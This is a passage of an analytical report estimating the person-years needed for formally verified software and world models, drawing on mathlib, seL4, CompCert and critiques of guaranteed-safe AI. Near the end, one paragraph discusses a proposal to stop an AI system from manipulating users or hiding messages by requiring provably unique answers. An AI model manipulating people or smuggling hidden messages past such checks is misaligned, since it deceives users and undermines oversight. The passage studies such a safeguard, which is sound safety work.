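| 31 December 2020 | 455,152 | 15,437 | 44,038 | 132 |
| 31 December 2021 | 745,259 | 24,861 | 72,847 | 209 |
| 28 October 2025 | 2,000,000 | | | |
| July 2026 | | 133,810 | 281,979 | 772 |

By September 2026, according to *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (2026), mathlib had more than 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions.

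These counts are easy to misread. A Lean user found that only about 1.25 million of the 2 million lines were left after removing comments and blank lines. Rothgang, in *Growing mathlib*, notes that software generates many of the definitions and theorems, so a count of theorems overstates how many people wrote by hand. The number of contributors includes everyone who has ever added something.

Mathlib has grown steadily. Commelin (2021) observed in *mathlib growth* that the number of lines added each month was stable although the number of contributors kept rising, and suggested that an old contributor might be leaving for every new one who arrived. The pattern seems to have continued. Mathlib added 290,000 lines in 2021 and an average of about 330,000 a year from then until October 2025, while the total number of contributors more than doubled.

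Every new result in mathlib can use the earlier ones. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026) counted 308,129 definitions, theorems and other entries in February 2026, with 8.4 million dependencies between them, or about 27 per entry. Other projects also build on mathlib. *TheoremGraph* (2026) covers 25 Lean libraries and finds that most dependencies in the smaller ones are on mathlib.

### The review queue

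A library like this only works if its parts fit together, and the proof assistant can't check that. A theorem may be correct but too narrow to be useful, or a contributor may define something in a way that makes every later proof awkward. Mathlib therefore requires a maintainer to approve every change. In August 2025 there were about 30 maintainers, many of whom also had teaching and other university duties. A larger group of reviewers helps them, and Baanen and colleagues report that a reviewer had already approved about one in three of the changes that maintainers accepted over the previous year.

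Yuan describes a problem in Mathlib, which had two definitions of the size of a p-adic complex number. Both had passed every automatic check, and they were mathematically identical, but Lean treated them as different. This caused conflicts until a contributor fixed the problem.

Many contributions to mathlib change after they first compile. In *MathlibPR*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026) collected 11,409 accepted contributions. For 3,687 of them, nearly a third, they found an earlier version that compiled without errors but that the contributor revised before acceptance. Maintainers also turn away correct work. *Sequencelib* (2026) describes a library that began with results the maintainers had judged unsuitable for mathlib, about Sylvester's sequence.

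The review queue is now the main limit on mathlib's growth, according to a roadmap that Xie and colleagues cite. The roadmap estimates that roughly 300 contributions are waiting for review, with a median wait of about two weeks. Baanen and colleagues give a figure of about 1,500, but they count all open contributions, including those waiting for their authors or for other changes. On 13 May 2026, the Lean community's *The mathlib review queue* (2026) listed a proof of a theorem about whole numbers that had spent 112 days in review, much longer than the median. AI tools are adding to the pressure on reviewers, and thequantummilkman's *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance* discusses a proposal to send AI-written proofs to a separate library that nobody reviews.

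### What mathlib may have cost

Wiedijk's rate of 2.5 person-years per megabyte gives one estimate of the work behind mathlib. If the average line has 40 characters, the 1.25 million lines of code come to 50 megabytes, or 125 person-years. With comments and blank lines included, the 2 million lines come to 80 megabytes, or 200 person-years. Flyspeck took 20 person-years for half a million lines. At that rate, mathlib would have taken 50 person-years for the code alone, or 80 for all 2 million lines. The estimates therefore range from 50 to 200 person-years depending on the assumptions, and neither rate comes from a Lean project.

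Both methods could miss much of the time spent on reviewing. Xie and colleagues counted 33,444 contributions to the Lean 4 version of mathlib that had been closed by April 2026. If people spent an average of one hour reviewing each, reviewing would add about 20 person-years, as much as the whole of Flyspeck. The one hour is a guess, and the real average could easily be several times higher or lower.

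Wiedijk's estimate looks like the right order of magnitude, but the available figures are too loosely matched to it for a closer check. Mathlib's 50 megabytes of code is close to the 56 he expected, and the effort could well have been around 140 person-years. However, its contributors didn't set out to formalize his 12 subjects. They wrote a great deal of research-level mathematics, while Baanen and colleagues concede that Isabelle's archive still has the strongest library for complex analysis, which is one of the 12. Wiedijk had noticed a similar mismatch in Mizar's library, which had already taken about 90 person-years but mostly covered topics outside the undergraduate curriculum.

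### Why a world model may be more like a library

Flyspeck had a fixed goal that Hales could state in one line, and the team built little that the proof didn't need. They avoided matrices, for example, and proved only a special case of the Jordan curve theorem. Engineers building a grid model, by contrast, would have to add new kinds of battery, market rules and equipment faults for as long as the grid operated, and many different proofs would rely on the same definitions.

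The model would also combine work from several fields. Even Flyspeck had three slightly different libraries for handling lists, and two definitions of a planar graph that the team had to prove compatible. Power engineers, meteorologists and economists would probably have many more differences to reconcile. Mathlib's solution is to keep everything in one library, since any part of mathematics could prove useful in combination with any other.

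Keeping everything in one library makes changes a lot of work, because a new definition can break proofs throughout it. The largest such change was the move from Lean 3 to Lean 4, which isn't compatible with it. A small group first prepared the tools, including a program that translated much of the code automatically, and the community then spent ten months converting about a million lines. It finished in 2023, leaving more than 5,000 notes about places where the translation wasn't faithful, and about 1,500 of them remained two years later. Flyspeck's scripts had to change even after the project was complete, because John Harrison changed how his HOL Light library handles limits.

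Reuse, by contrast, reduces the work for later projects. A team starting a grid model would have to define power flow, storage and faults before it could prove anything interesting, but a second team could start from those definitions, much as Commelin's group started from mathlib. An estimate that multiplies the effort for one theorem by the number of theorems would leave out this saving, as well as the work of review, which grows with every contribution. Mathlib's reviewers need to know the mathematics and how other people will use it. Reviewers of a grid model would also need to know whether each definition matches how real transformers and customers behave.

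## Can effort be predicted from size?

Effort rises with the length of a proof, but nobody knows that length in advance. The seL4 team therefore looked for a link between proof length and things they could measure earlier, such as the size of the code or specification. They found strong correlations in finished work, but no formula that works for a new project.

### Effort, code and specifications

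*Productivity for Proof Engineering* (Staples, Jeffery and Andronick, 2014) compares the final length of six proofs and three specifications connected with seL4, in lines of Isabelle, with the person-weeks each took. The points lay close to a straight line, so a proof twice as long took about twice the work. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) gives an R² of 0.914, meaning the line accounts for about 91% of the variation in effort.

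The researchers also compared the effort behind 24 individual contributions with the number of lines each had changed. The fit was just as good (R² = 0.93), but the effort per line was very different, probably because this count includes lines later rewritten or deleted. All these data come from one team using one proof assistant. Across the five verified systems compared earlier, output ranged from about 5,000 to 20,000 lines per person-year, so a rate from one team could be wrong by a factor of four for another.

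Staples, Kolanski and colleagues (2013) looked for something they could measure before the proof exists. For each of seL4's system calls, they compared the amount of C code behind it with the length of its specification. The correlation was 0.92 for the abstract specification and 0.95 for the executable one. Function points, a standard way of estimating a program's size from its requirements, had a correlation of only 0.19 with the C code. An estimator would therefore need a formal specification, and the team has already done part of the work by the time one exists.

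### Larger statements have much longer proofs

*Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) looked for a link between a theorem's statement and the length of its proof. It analysed 15,018 theorems and lemmas from six projects, with more than 215,000 lines of proof in total. Four of the projects were parts of the seL4 verification. The other two came from Isabelle's public archive: JinjaThreads, about a language similar to Java, and a proof about SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true.

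The size of a statement was the number of distinct definitions needed to write it, including the definitions that those rely on. "The kernel preserves its invariants" is a short sentence but a large statement, because it relies on the definitions of the whole kernel and every invariant. The size of a proof included every lemma from the same project that the proof used.

In all six projects, proof length grew roughly with the square of statement size. For the invariants of seL4's abstract specification, Matichuk (2018), in *Automation for Proof Engineering*, gives this formula, where x is the number of definitions:

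lines of proof ≈ 0.0433x² − 4.40x + 100

It gives about 7,800 lines of proof for a statement with 475 definitions and 34,900 for one with 949, so doubling the number of definitions makes the proof about 4.5 times as long.

The fit depends on which definitions one counts. "C is either true or false" has a one-line proof however complicated C is, but a raw count includes everything in C's definition. Many lemmas in the proof of seL4's confidentiality similarly mentioned the entire abstract specification while stating something much more general. With raw counts, R² ranged from 0.154 for that project to 0.845. When Matichuk and colleagues left out definitions whose content the proof never used, R² rose to between 0.694 and 0.937. An estimator can't calculate this better measure in advance, because no one knows which definitions a proof uses until it is finished, though an experienced engineer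 might be able to guess it.

A high R² across thousands of lemmas also doesn't guarantee a good estimate for the main theorem, which matters most to people estimating effort. The table compares the actual length of each project's main proof with the length predicted by that project's own formula.

| Project | R² | Definitions in main theorem | Lines from formula | Actual lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
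| seL4 invariants | 0.94 | 949 | 34,900 | 32,200 |
| seL4 design proof | 0.80 | 1,746 | 57,100 | 67,900 |
| seL4 integrity | 0.89 | 1,083 | 6,100 | 8,100 |
| seL4 confidentiality | 0.73 | 1,323 | 9,200 | 19,600 |
| JinjaThreads | 0.69 | 453 | 16,900 | 39,800 |
| SAT solvers | 0.80 | 57 | 9,200 | 21,800 |

Matichuk fitted a separate formula to each of the six projects' finished proofs, yet in three projects the formula gives less than half the true length. Using a formula from another project would be much less accurate. For a statement with 400 definitions, the integrity formula gives about 660 lines and the JinjaThreads formula about 12,500.

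The quadratic pattern is also far from universal. When Blanchette and colleagues later repeated the analysis on Isabelle's whole archive, Klein and colleagues report, the pattern fit well (R² above 0.7) in only about 50 of some 200 entries, mostly ones about software. Matichuk explains why no formula could work for every program. A few lines of code can assert that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and verifying them is at least as hard as proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Conversely, a program of 100,000 complicated lines is trivial to verify if it exits before reaching them.

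### From one property to a whole project

Matichuk suggests a reason for the quadratic pattern. If a team has to prove n properties about k lines of code, and each property needs some proof for each line, the proof has about n × k parts. In a kernel, n and k grow together, because a new data structure adds invariants that every existing function must preserve and functions that must preserve every existing invariant. Doubling the kernel therefore roughly quadruples the proof, while doubling the code without adding properties only doubles it.

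The quadratic pattern for single theorems doesn't mean that whole projects follow it. The six projects don't lie on one curve. The main theorem about seL4's invariants has 17 times as many definitions as the one about SAT solvers, but its proof is only 1.5 times as long. Adding up the proof lengths of a project's theorems would also overstate the total, because it would count a lemma that supports ten theorems ten times.

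The structure of a project can greatly affect the effort it takes. Suppose that a proof about n definitions takes 0.04 × n² lines, which is roughly the main term in the formula for seL4's invariants. Proving one property that involves 1,000 definitions then takes 40,000 lines. If engineers can replace it with ten independent properties of 100 definitions each, each proof takes 400 lines, for a total of 4,000. At 10,000 lines per person-year, the work falls from four person-years to about five person-months.

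Gernot Heiser, a member of the seL4 team, gives the general rule in his 2025 blog post *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* that splitting a system into k equal, independent modules divides the verification effort by k. He calls this vastly oversimplified, since the modules' specifications will almost certainly add up to more than the original, and someone still has to prove that the modules work together. If each module in the example needs 50 more definitions to describe what it expects from the others, its proof grows to 900 lines and the total to 9,000, not counting the proof that the modules work together.

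Interactions between modules can undo the rest of the saving. Under the same formula, a property about two modules together involves 200 definitions and needs 1,600 lines, which is 800 more than the two separate proofs. Ten modules form 45 pairs, any of which may need such a proof.

| Arrangement, without the extra definitions | Lines of proof |
|---|---|
| One property about everything | 40,000 |
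| Ten independent modules | 4,000 |
| Ten modules in a row, each interacting only with its neighbours | 11,200 |
| Ten modules, every pair interacting | 40,000 |

If every pair of parts interacts, splitting the system saves no effort. Heiser thinks seL4 is close to this case, and describes a microkernel as what remains after the easy parts are taken out of a kernel. Matichuk warns that a program of 100,000 lines, ten times the size of seL4, would probably need tens of millions of lines of proof. That is plausible for a program as tightly connected as a kernel, but a program that splits into nearly independent parts could need far less proof.

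### Why proof-to-code ratios mislead

Heiser wrote his post because researchers kept using proof-to-code ratios to compare how efficiently teams verify software. He quotes a peer-reviewed paper that lists 20 lines of proof per line of code for seL4 and 5 for Ironclad, a newer system. The teams may have proved very different things, so the lower ratio may not mean that Ironclad was verified more efficiently.

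His example is a sorting program. One team might prove only that the output is in ascending order and has the right length, while another also proves that it contains the same numbers as the input. The second proof is longer although the code is the same, so the team that proves more gets the worse ratio.

Heiser therefore prefers to compare proof length with specification length, and expects the proof to grow with the square of the specification. The table gives his figures for four systems in thousands of lines, and the last column shows proof length divided by the square of specification length. SeKVM is a hypervisor, and this version of CertiKOS is larger than the one Fisher and colleagues listed.

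| System | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof ÷ code | Proof ÷ specification² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 6.9 |
| SeKVM | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| CertiKOS | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 48 |
| Ironclad | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 2.7 |

Heiser's figure for seL4 is below the usual 200,000 lines because it excludes software-generated proofs. seL4 needed three times as much proof as SeKVM by the ordinary ratio, but the two look about equally efficient when the size of their specifications is taken into account. Across all four systems, though, the last column varies 18-fold and the ordinary ratio only fourfold, so the square of specification size isn't a better predictor here. Heiser doesn't claim that it is, and warns against concluding much from so few systems. The comparison also goes beyond the evidence from Matichuk and colleagues, who counted the definitions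 behind single statements rather than lines of specification. Klein and colleagues say that researchers still need to show that the two measures are correlated.

The criticism of the ratio still holds, because anyone who multiplies seL4's ratio by the expected length of a world model assumes that the model's properties will be about as demanding as seL4's.

Ironclad's figures are also low because its developers used Dafny, a language whose tools search for much of the proof automatically. Heiser's chart suggests that projects using such tools need about a fifth as much proof for a specification of a given size, although he doesn't offer this as a prediction. Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experienced Dafny users and concluded that such tools remain rare in ordinary software development because they still take significant effort.

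### What makes a second project cheaper

The simplest way to save effort is to reuse earlier work. The seL4 team spent nine person-years on tools and libraries, which include general facts about fixed-size machine numbers that another project could use unchanged. Teams can also reuse proof methods. Many simple facts about lists, for example, can be proved the same way, by induction and then simplification. Matichuk's Eisbach, an extension of Isabelle, lets people name such a procedure and call it in other proofs. He used it on parts of seL4's design proof and reports that they became much shorter.

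Engineers can also design a system so that less of it needs proof. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes CAmkES, a tool that the researchers behind the verified helicopter used to build systems from separate components on top of seL4. Engineers specify the components and their connections, and CAmkES generates the connecting code and a proof that, for example, calling a function in another component has the same effect as calling it directly. seL4 isolates the components, so engineers can reason about each one separately, which is close to the low-effort case in the worked example. When the article appeared, the generated proofs covered only one kind of connection. The method also saves less effort when safety depends on the behavior of many components rather than on their isolation.

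Cogent, a programming language from the same research group, extends this idea to the code inside a component. *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* explains that the compiler translates a Cogent program into C and also produces an Isabelle specification and a proof that the C code matches it. People then have to reason only about the specification, which looks almost the same as the original program.

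Cogent makes this possible by restricting what programmers can write. Its main rule is that a program must use each reference to changeable data exactly once, so two parts of the program can never hold references to the same memory. The seL4 team had to prove by hand that objects in memory don't overlap and that pointers lead to valid objects, but Cogent's compiler handles both. However, Cogent has no loops or recursion, and some common data structures break its rules. Programmers have to write those parts in C and verify them by hand, although they can then reuse them.

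The researchers wrote two file systems in Cogent and verified two important operations of one of them, BilbyFs. The proofs took about 0.69 person-months per 100 lines of Cogent, compared with 1.65 per 100 lines of C for seL4. That is 58% less, but Klein and colleagues claim a reduction of only a third to a half, because finishing the BilbyFs proof might reveal invariants they had missed. The Cogent figure leaves out the work of creating Cogent, and the seL4 figure seems to leave out similar groundwork. At 1.65 person-months per 100 lines, seL4's 8,700 lines would take about 12 person-years, close to the 11 that Heiser gives for verifying the kernel without its reusable libraries. Some of the saving may also come from differences between a kernel and a file system rather than from Cogent. The file systems generally ran within 10–20% of the speed of versions written directly in C, though a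 few operations were up to ten times slower.

### When the verified system changes

seL4's proofs have kept growing since 2009, from 200,000 lines to more than 600,000 by the time of *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, while the kernel stayed at about 10,000 lines of C. Klein and Kolanski (2021), in *Proof Robustness in the seL4 verification*, put the total at a million lines. By then the proofs covered security properties and three families of processor instead of one. They give no figure for the effort. At the original rate of about 10,000 lines per person-year, the additional 800,000 lines would have taken 80 person-years, but the true figure is probably much lower because many of the lines adapt existing proofs to another processor.

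The effort a change takes depends more on which parts of the kernel it affects than on its size. Klein and colleagues recall that one small change, apparently the feature for faster replies, required reworking 17% of the proof. Other changes had little effect outside their own part of the kernel. On the project's mailing list, Gerwin Klein (2015) called predicting the effort "a bit of a black art". He wrote that many cases are easy to predict, but that changing something central can invalidate much of the proof. He considered the upkeep significant but sustainable, partly because the team chose changes that suited seL4's design. Anyone else who wanted a new verified feature had to fund it.

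Supporting new processors meant reorganizing the proofs. Brecknell (2020), in *Adapting to demand*, explains that the original team had kept general code apart from code for a particular processor, but had let the proofs about them depend on each other. Maintainers later moved the general proofs into shared files, where they state their assumptions about the processor explicitly, and they prove for each processor that those assumptions hold. This lets them reuse many proofs about invariants, although Isabelle still has to recheck the shared ones for each processor. Brecknell also reports that the team still spends time on proofs about quirks in the design of the Haskell prototype, which nobody runs any more.

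Changes to the tools also create work, since a new version of Isabelle can break proofs about code that nobody has touched. Klein and Kolanski recommend automating small, repetitive steps and hiding details that are likely to change, but they warn that both require foresight and that a change which breaks an abstraction can take a lot of work to fix. They also check the proofs automatically whenever someone changes the code. Developers can test a change against the proofs before submitting it, to see whether it will create work for the verification team.

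## Do these projects resemble the work of modelling the world?

seL4, CompCert and Flyspeck all started from things that people had already defined. Kepler's conjecture is a mathematical statement. The seL4 and CompCert teams had to write formal models of C and of processors, but people invented both, so anyone unsure how they should behave can consult a standard or a manual. Nobody designed the weather that drives demand on a power grid, and no manual covers it.

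A world model needs validation, which hardly appears in the published person-years for verification projects. Validation means checking the model or the specification against the world, or against what people want. A proof shows only that a conclusion follows from the model. Suppose a proof shows that a grid controller never loads a transformer beyond the limit given in the model. Engineers still have to measure real transformers to find out whether they survive at that limit, and an old transformer in a heatwave may fail at a load that a new one survived in a laboratory.

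### What the finished projects took on trust

The seL4 team limited how much it had to validate by making assumptions about whatever lay outside its definitions. Most of the 2009 assumptions remain on the current list, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. They cover about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, 1,200 lines of startup code, and the hardware, which must work "as the formal model predicts". Some devices can write to memory without going through the processor and could overwrite the kernel, so the proof holds only if a system has no such devices or they behave correctly.

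The proof of confidentiality assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak, and the team knows this assumption is false. The model leaves out timing, and a program may be able to infer a secret from how long an operation takes. The proof is still valid, but it covers only the channels in the model.

The list of assumptions for a kernel fits on a page, and nearly all of them are about things people engineered. The list for a power grid would include assumptions about weather, customers and ageing equipment, and describing these would be a large part of the work.

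*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper about software written by AI agents, argues that nobody could certify that such a list is complete. To do so, someone would have to compare the model with a full description of every condition that could matter, and that description would be another model, which might also leave something out. The world also changes, so a model that is adequate today may not be next year. Measurement can narrow the gap between the model and the world but can't prove that the gap has closed.

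This is a difficulty for Dalrymple and colleagues, who want the world model to cover every effect relevant to safety. It matters less to a grid operator who only needs the chance of an error to be small.

### Where verified systems have failed

Two studies looked for bugs in verified software, and both found them almost entirely outside the proofs. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tested compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. Each program has only one correct result, so the researchers compiled it with several compilers and ran each version. If one version's result differed from the majority, the compiler that produced it probably had a bug. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

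CompCert also had bugs at first. In one test, an early version compiled a program that checks whether −1 is less than or equal to a number that is always 0 or 1. The answer is always yes, but the compiled program answered no. This bug and five similar ones were in the part of CompCert that reads C programs, which Leroy had not yet verified.

Two more bugs came from an error in the formal model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction has only 16 bits for that number, enough for −32,768 to 32,767. The model didn't include this limit, so the proof was correct for the model even though a real PowerPC can't accept the number. The assembler, which turns instructions into binary, rejected the code, so the error did no harm.

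Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code bugs in the optimizing passes that Leroy had verified, although they found such bugs in all the other compilers. After Leroy extended the verified part, they tested the new version for about six years of processor time and found none.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems that keep data consistent across several computers. Over more than eight months, they found 16 bugs, 11 of them in the thin layer of code that connects the verified program to the network and disks.

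Most of these 11 came from wrong assumptions. Verdi, one of the three systems, was written as if a single call to the operating system would always return a client's whole request, so it crashed when only part of the request had arrived. Another, Chapar, was written as if the network never lost or duplicated messages, but it used a protocol that can do both. Verdi could also crash if one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. A function generated from verified code would then run out of a type of memory that the proof didn't cover, even though the function's logic was correct.

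The specification of the third system, IronFleet, didn't require the server to carry out each request exactly once. The researchers changed seven lines to switch off the handling of duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about this and didn't consider it a bug. The build tool had a more basic fault: it reported success if the program that searched for proofs crashed, even when the code being checked asserted something false.

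The table sorts the bugs from both studies by where they lay. It leaves out a handful of cases in which CompCert itself crashed.

| Where the fault lay | CompCert | Three distributed systems |
|---|---|---|
| Logic covered by the proofs | 0 | 0 |
| Unverified code and its assumptions | 6 | 11 |
| Specification or formal model | 2 | 2 |
| Verification tools | not tested | 3 |

The zeros in the first row are good evidence that proof works. Fonseca and colleagues searched for mistakes in the verified protocols and found none, while users of four comparable unverified systems had reported 12 in one year. The rest of the pattern is less certain. The three distributed systems were research prototypes, and the study excluded bugs in the operating system and hardware, so it didn't measure how often assumptions about them fail.

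Recent verification by AI has run into the same problems. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes an AI agent's implementation of FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme that comes in several sizes. The agent wrote one step correctly only for the smallest size, yet every proof succeeded. Only tests with known answers for the larger sizes exposed the mistake. The reviewers in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) found that published standards can be wrong too. Proof work sometimes helps uncover such errors. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that AI agents verifying a small operating system called xv6 also found a bug in the model of the processor.

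The mistakes were ordinary, which is worrying for guaranteed-safe AI. The developers of Verdi and Chapar were experts, yet they misjudged how networks and operating systems behave, even though people designed those systems. Modelling a grid would require many more assumptions, often about things that nobody designed.

### Is modelling the bottleneck?

The critic Andrew Dickson discusses the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars, for which engineers used a formal tool to check the design of a computer that helped the rover land. The guarantee covered errors in that design, not the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%.

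Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software testing tool, made a related criticism in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. After proving something about a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality, so in Hatfield-Dodds's view the proof has only "moved around" the problem. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer researchers to spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

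Ammann answers both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agrees that the guarantees are about a model and that no model is perfect, but argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. Her main tool is conservative over-approximation, which means using a model that allows more than can happen, so that its bounds stay valid. If T is everything the real grid could do, M is everything the model allows and S is everything safe, the argument is:

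if T ⊆ M and M ⊆ S, then T ⊆ S

Validation has to establish that the model includes everything that can happen (T ⊆ M), which is much easier than predicting exactly what will happen. The proof establishes that everything in the model is safe (M ⊆ S). Suppose a model allows electricity demand on a winter evening to be anywhere from 30 to 50 gigawatts, and a controller is safe across that range. If demand turns out to be 43, the model was right and the controller is safe, whereas a model that predicted exactly 42 would have been wrong.

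Dickson also objects that a model needs detailed data about the world's initial state. Such data barely exist for human biology. Google researchers spent years mapping a cubic millimetre of brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map filled 1.4 petabytes. Ammann replies that only exact predictions require complete data. To guarantee that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, engineers may only need to know that it starts between 10 and 20. This is a good answer wherever people can measure such ranges, as they can for much of a power grid.

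The main difficulty with over-approximation is that a model can be too cautious to be useful. If it allows for demand of 80 gigawatts on a grid that can supply only 60, no controller can meet a specification that forbids blackouts. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone can find models wide enough to be right but still narrow enough to prove anything important. Ammann's example of a useful simplification is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, and three extra simulated springs were a good enough substitute. But she concedes that this model has no certified limit on its error, so although it is evidence that simple models can work, it doesn't show that they can support a guarantee.

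Ammann would have a more conservative system take over if monitoring showed that the real system had diverged from the model. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but thinks it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That goes too far, because the guarantee depends on the model being right, and a monitor can detect when it isn't.

A related design reduces how far ahead the model has to predict. An advanced controller runs the system as long as a proof shows that, over the next couple of steps, a simpler backup controller could still bring it back to safety. Engineers then need an accurate forecast for minutes rather than months. They still need a model to determine which states the backup can recover from, and they have to know which state the system is in. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, makes the same point about mathematical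 safety limits on controllers. Operators of such machines often rely on lower speeds, restricted areas and human supervision instead.

### Why more effort may not be enough

Dickson's argument about effort is the most relevant to the person-year estimates. Experts have spent on the order of millions of hours on basic physics, biological models and brain scanning, but these fields are still far from producing the models that Dickson thinks safety proofs would need. At 2,000 hours per person-year, each million hours is 500 person-years, or about 22 times the effort that went into seL4.

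This is a poor estimate of how much work a world model would take. The experts weren't trying to build conservative models for safety proofs, and "millions of hours" is probably far too low for all the work in those fields. The argument is stronger as a warning about the limits of effort. A proof engineer who works for another year will probably produce more proof, but a biologist who doesn't know how a protein behaves may need an experiment, which may not give a clear answer.

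Ammann expects AI to speed up modelling. An AI assistant could draft parts of a model, search the scientific literature and look for surprising consequences that reveal a mistake, while human experts check the result. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, tested the drafting step. They gave five language models written descriptions of nine simple games and asked for formal models of them. Of the 135 results, 134 were mechanically valid, meaning, for example, that they ran and their probabilities added up to one. Only 28 exactly matched the structure of the researchers' own models, and the most common error was adding structure that those models didn't have.

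The other 106 weren't necessarily wrong, since two good models can divide the same situation into different states. The researchers had also switched off the language models' reasoning mode, so the test probably understates what AI can do. But it shows that the fact that a model runs is only weak evidence that it is faithful. The researchers could write a reference for these games because the rules were known. Most real situations have nothing comparable to check a draft against.

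### A test case: screening DNA

Companies and laboratories use synthesis machines to make DNA to order, and someone could use one to make parts of a dangerous virus. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that these machines should operate only with a proof of safety. How hard it is to produce that proof depends heavily on what it has to show.

The critics are clearly right about the most ambitious version, which would prove that a given sequence can't harm people. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Dickson argues that it would require simulating a virus inside a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

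Ammann suggests asking the narrower question of whether the virus could get into a human cell at all. This would mean comparing each protein the virus makes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and modelling only a tiny patch of cell membrane. If no pair lets the virus in, it can't infect anyone. The test is an over-approximation because it would also block viruses that can enter cells but are harmless or even useful, including those used in some gene therapies.

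The test is far easier than simulating a body, but it might still be so cautious that it rejects almost everything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a virus makes 10 proteins and human cells display 3,000, which gives 30,000 pairs. If the model wrongly flags one harmless pair in 1,000, it will flag about 30 pairs for a harmless virus. If the errors are independent, the chance that such a virus passes is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. For half of all harmless viruses to pass, the model could wrongly flag only about one pair in 43,000.

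The test could also miss real dangers. HIV normally uses two surface proteins, one after the other, to enter a cell, so a model that covered one pair at a time might not show that the virus can get in. And a sequence can be dangerous without helping a virus enter a cell, for instance if it encodes a toxin. Ammann's fuller plan, which she says is too hard for current capabilities, would use the test to flag sequences for further work, such as developing antibodies against them.

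Omohundro has since defended an even narrower version, in which a biosafety board lists the permitted sequences and the machine can make nothing else. Engineers would only have to prove that the machine checks each order against the list correctly and that nobody can bypass the check. That is a software and hardware problem, much like seL4. The board would still have to use biology to decide what is safe, including what someone could build by joining permitted pieces together, and researchers couldn't make anything new until the board had approved it.

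### Where the yardstick fits

The DNA case suggests that figures from seL4 or CompCert are most useful when people designed the system they want to verify, and when little else has to be true for the proof to matter.

| Task | What people still have to validate | Fit with seL4 and CompCert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified software | Specification, models of the processor and operating system | Good |
| Verified hardware | Specification, and whether each chip matches its design | Good for the design |
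| Controlling a power grid | Limits of equipment, ranges for weather and demand, possible faults | Partial |
| Predicting which DNA is harmful | How proteins, cells and bodies behave | Poor |
| Preventing an AI from manipulating people | How individuals react to what they read | Poor |

Dickson asks how anyone could know that a physical machine matches its verified design, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods for tying a proof to a particular system. These methods could show that nobody has swapped the proof or the design, but finding a faulty transistor still takes physical inspection or testing.

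A power grid falls in the middle because it combines designed equipment with weather and customers. Customers are easier to model together than one at a time. If a million households use electricity independently, the random variation in their total use, relative to its size, is a thousandth of that for a single household. The variation doesn't average out this way when households respond to the same cause, such as a heatwave that makes them switch on air conditioning, so the model also has to include these shared causes.

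Ammann herself thinks guaranteed-safe AI suits grids and supply chains, which scientists understand well, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what one person does. Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates cite such closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of powerful general AI to argue that it is important. Ammann answers that securing software and infrastructure would already make it harder for people or AI systems to cause large-scale harm. That is a good reason to do the work, but it is a more limited goal than controlling everything an advanced AI might do.

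Ammann has one proposal for AI systems that might manipulate their users. The AI would have to prove that its answer is the only correct one. It could then only give that answer or refuse, so it would have almost no room to hide a message or choose persuasive wording. This requires no model of human psychology, but it only works for tasks with a single provably correct answer, which excludes most advice and conversation.

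## How many person-years would a verified world model take at historical rates?

At the rates of the seL4 project, verifying a million lines of code would take 1,400 to 2,900 person-years if effort grows in proportion to size, and about 159,000 person-years if it grows with the square of size. These figures show how much the estimate depends on the scaling assumption. They can't serve as a forecast because they are extrapolated from seL4 alone, which is a small and unusually interconnected program.

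### From a kernel to a million lines

Verifying the kernel itself took about 12 person-years, and the whole project, including tools and abandoned work, took about 25. For 8,700 lines of C, that is 1.4 or 2.9 person-years per thousand lines. A million lines is 115 times the length of seL4, so starting from the 12 person-years gives:

- effort proportional to size: 12 × 115 ≈ 1,400 person-years
- effort proportional to the square of size: 12 × 115² ≈ 159,000 person-years

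Starting from 25 person-years instead of 12 roughly doubles either estimate. If effort grows with the square of the model's length instead of linearly, the estimate is 115 times as large, and that factor increases for longer models. The estimate therefore depends far more on how effort scales than on which of seL4's totals one starts from.

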